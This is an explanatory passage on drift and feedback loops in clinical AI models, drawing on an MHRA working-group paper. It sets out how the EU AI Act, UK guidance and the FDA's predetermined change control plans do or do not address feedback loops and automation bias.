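Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report the consensus of a working group hosted by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. They divide drift into three types:

- Covariate drift is a change in the inputs, such as when a software update to mammography equipment altered the images and tripled the rate at which an unchanged AI recalled patients.
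- Target drift is a change in how common the outcome is or how people label it.
- Concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

They acknowledge that a sepsis model can cause all three at once. Its alerts lead to early treatment, which changes patients' measurements, what doctors order and how the inputs relate to the recorded outcome. They write that working out how much each type contributes to a decline is still an open problem.

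The paper recommends deciding how urgently to respond by considering the drift's speed, size, cause and potential harm. This is sensible, but the paper's three types of drift describe statistical patterns rather than causes. When staff prevent deteriorations, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, which looks like concept drift. The paper's general remedy for concept drift is to update or recalibrate the model. On the example ward, that would teach the model that patients whom staff rescued were never at risk.

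### What the rules require

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market or put into service". Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and address any such loops with appropriate measures.

It isn't clear whether the article's phrase "continue to learn" covers a model that engineers retrain once a year. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes periodic updates from dynamic models, which adapt continually as new patients arrive. The phrase most naturally describes dynamic models. But a yearly update can pass on the same errors, and Adam and colleagues found that the frequency of updates mattered little if engineers kept all the old data.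 Excluding periodic retraining would therefore miss much of the problem the article is meant to prevent.

Article 10 partly closes this gap. It requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for certain harmful biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This requirement isn't limited to systems that learn continuously. Neither provision clearly covers a frozen model whose threshold or muting rules change because staff ignore its alerts.

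Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much. Awareness may not be enough, since the physicians trained in AI in the Pakistani trial still did worse when the advice contained errors. The passage also doesn't mention the opposite habit of ignoring correct alerts.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as assessing visa applications, and the later one to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Ordinary coding assistants generally fall outside the high-risk category.

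In the UK, the developer of a medical AI device must show that it performs as intended throughout its life. Rotalinti and colleagues explain that regulators usually enforce this through audits and manufacturers' surveillance rather than by monitoring devices directly. Under UK data protection guidance, AI systems should also remain statistically accurate after release. As the paper describes them, these rules would cover the harm a feedback loop causes but don't require a specific test for feedback loops.

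The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers get approval for some future updates through a predetermined change control plan. According to Rotalinti and colleagues, the plan sets out the intended changes, how the manufacturer will validate them and how it will reverse an update that worsens performance. None of this shows how users behave, such as whether clinicians have started to ignore alerts or accept answers without checking.

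A manufacturer could therefore follow its plan, retrain a model on labels that clinicians had copied from the previous version, and validate it on more labels of the same kind. The new version would appear to perform well, so the manufacturer would have no reason to reverse the update. Plans could prevent this by requiring test data from hidden alerts or independent labels. But *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the agency had a plan for surveillance after release.
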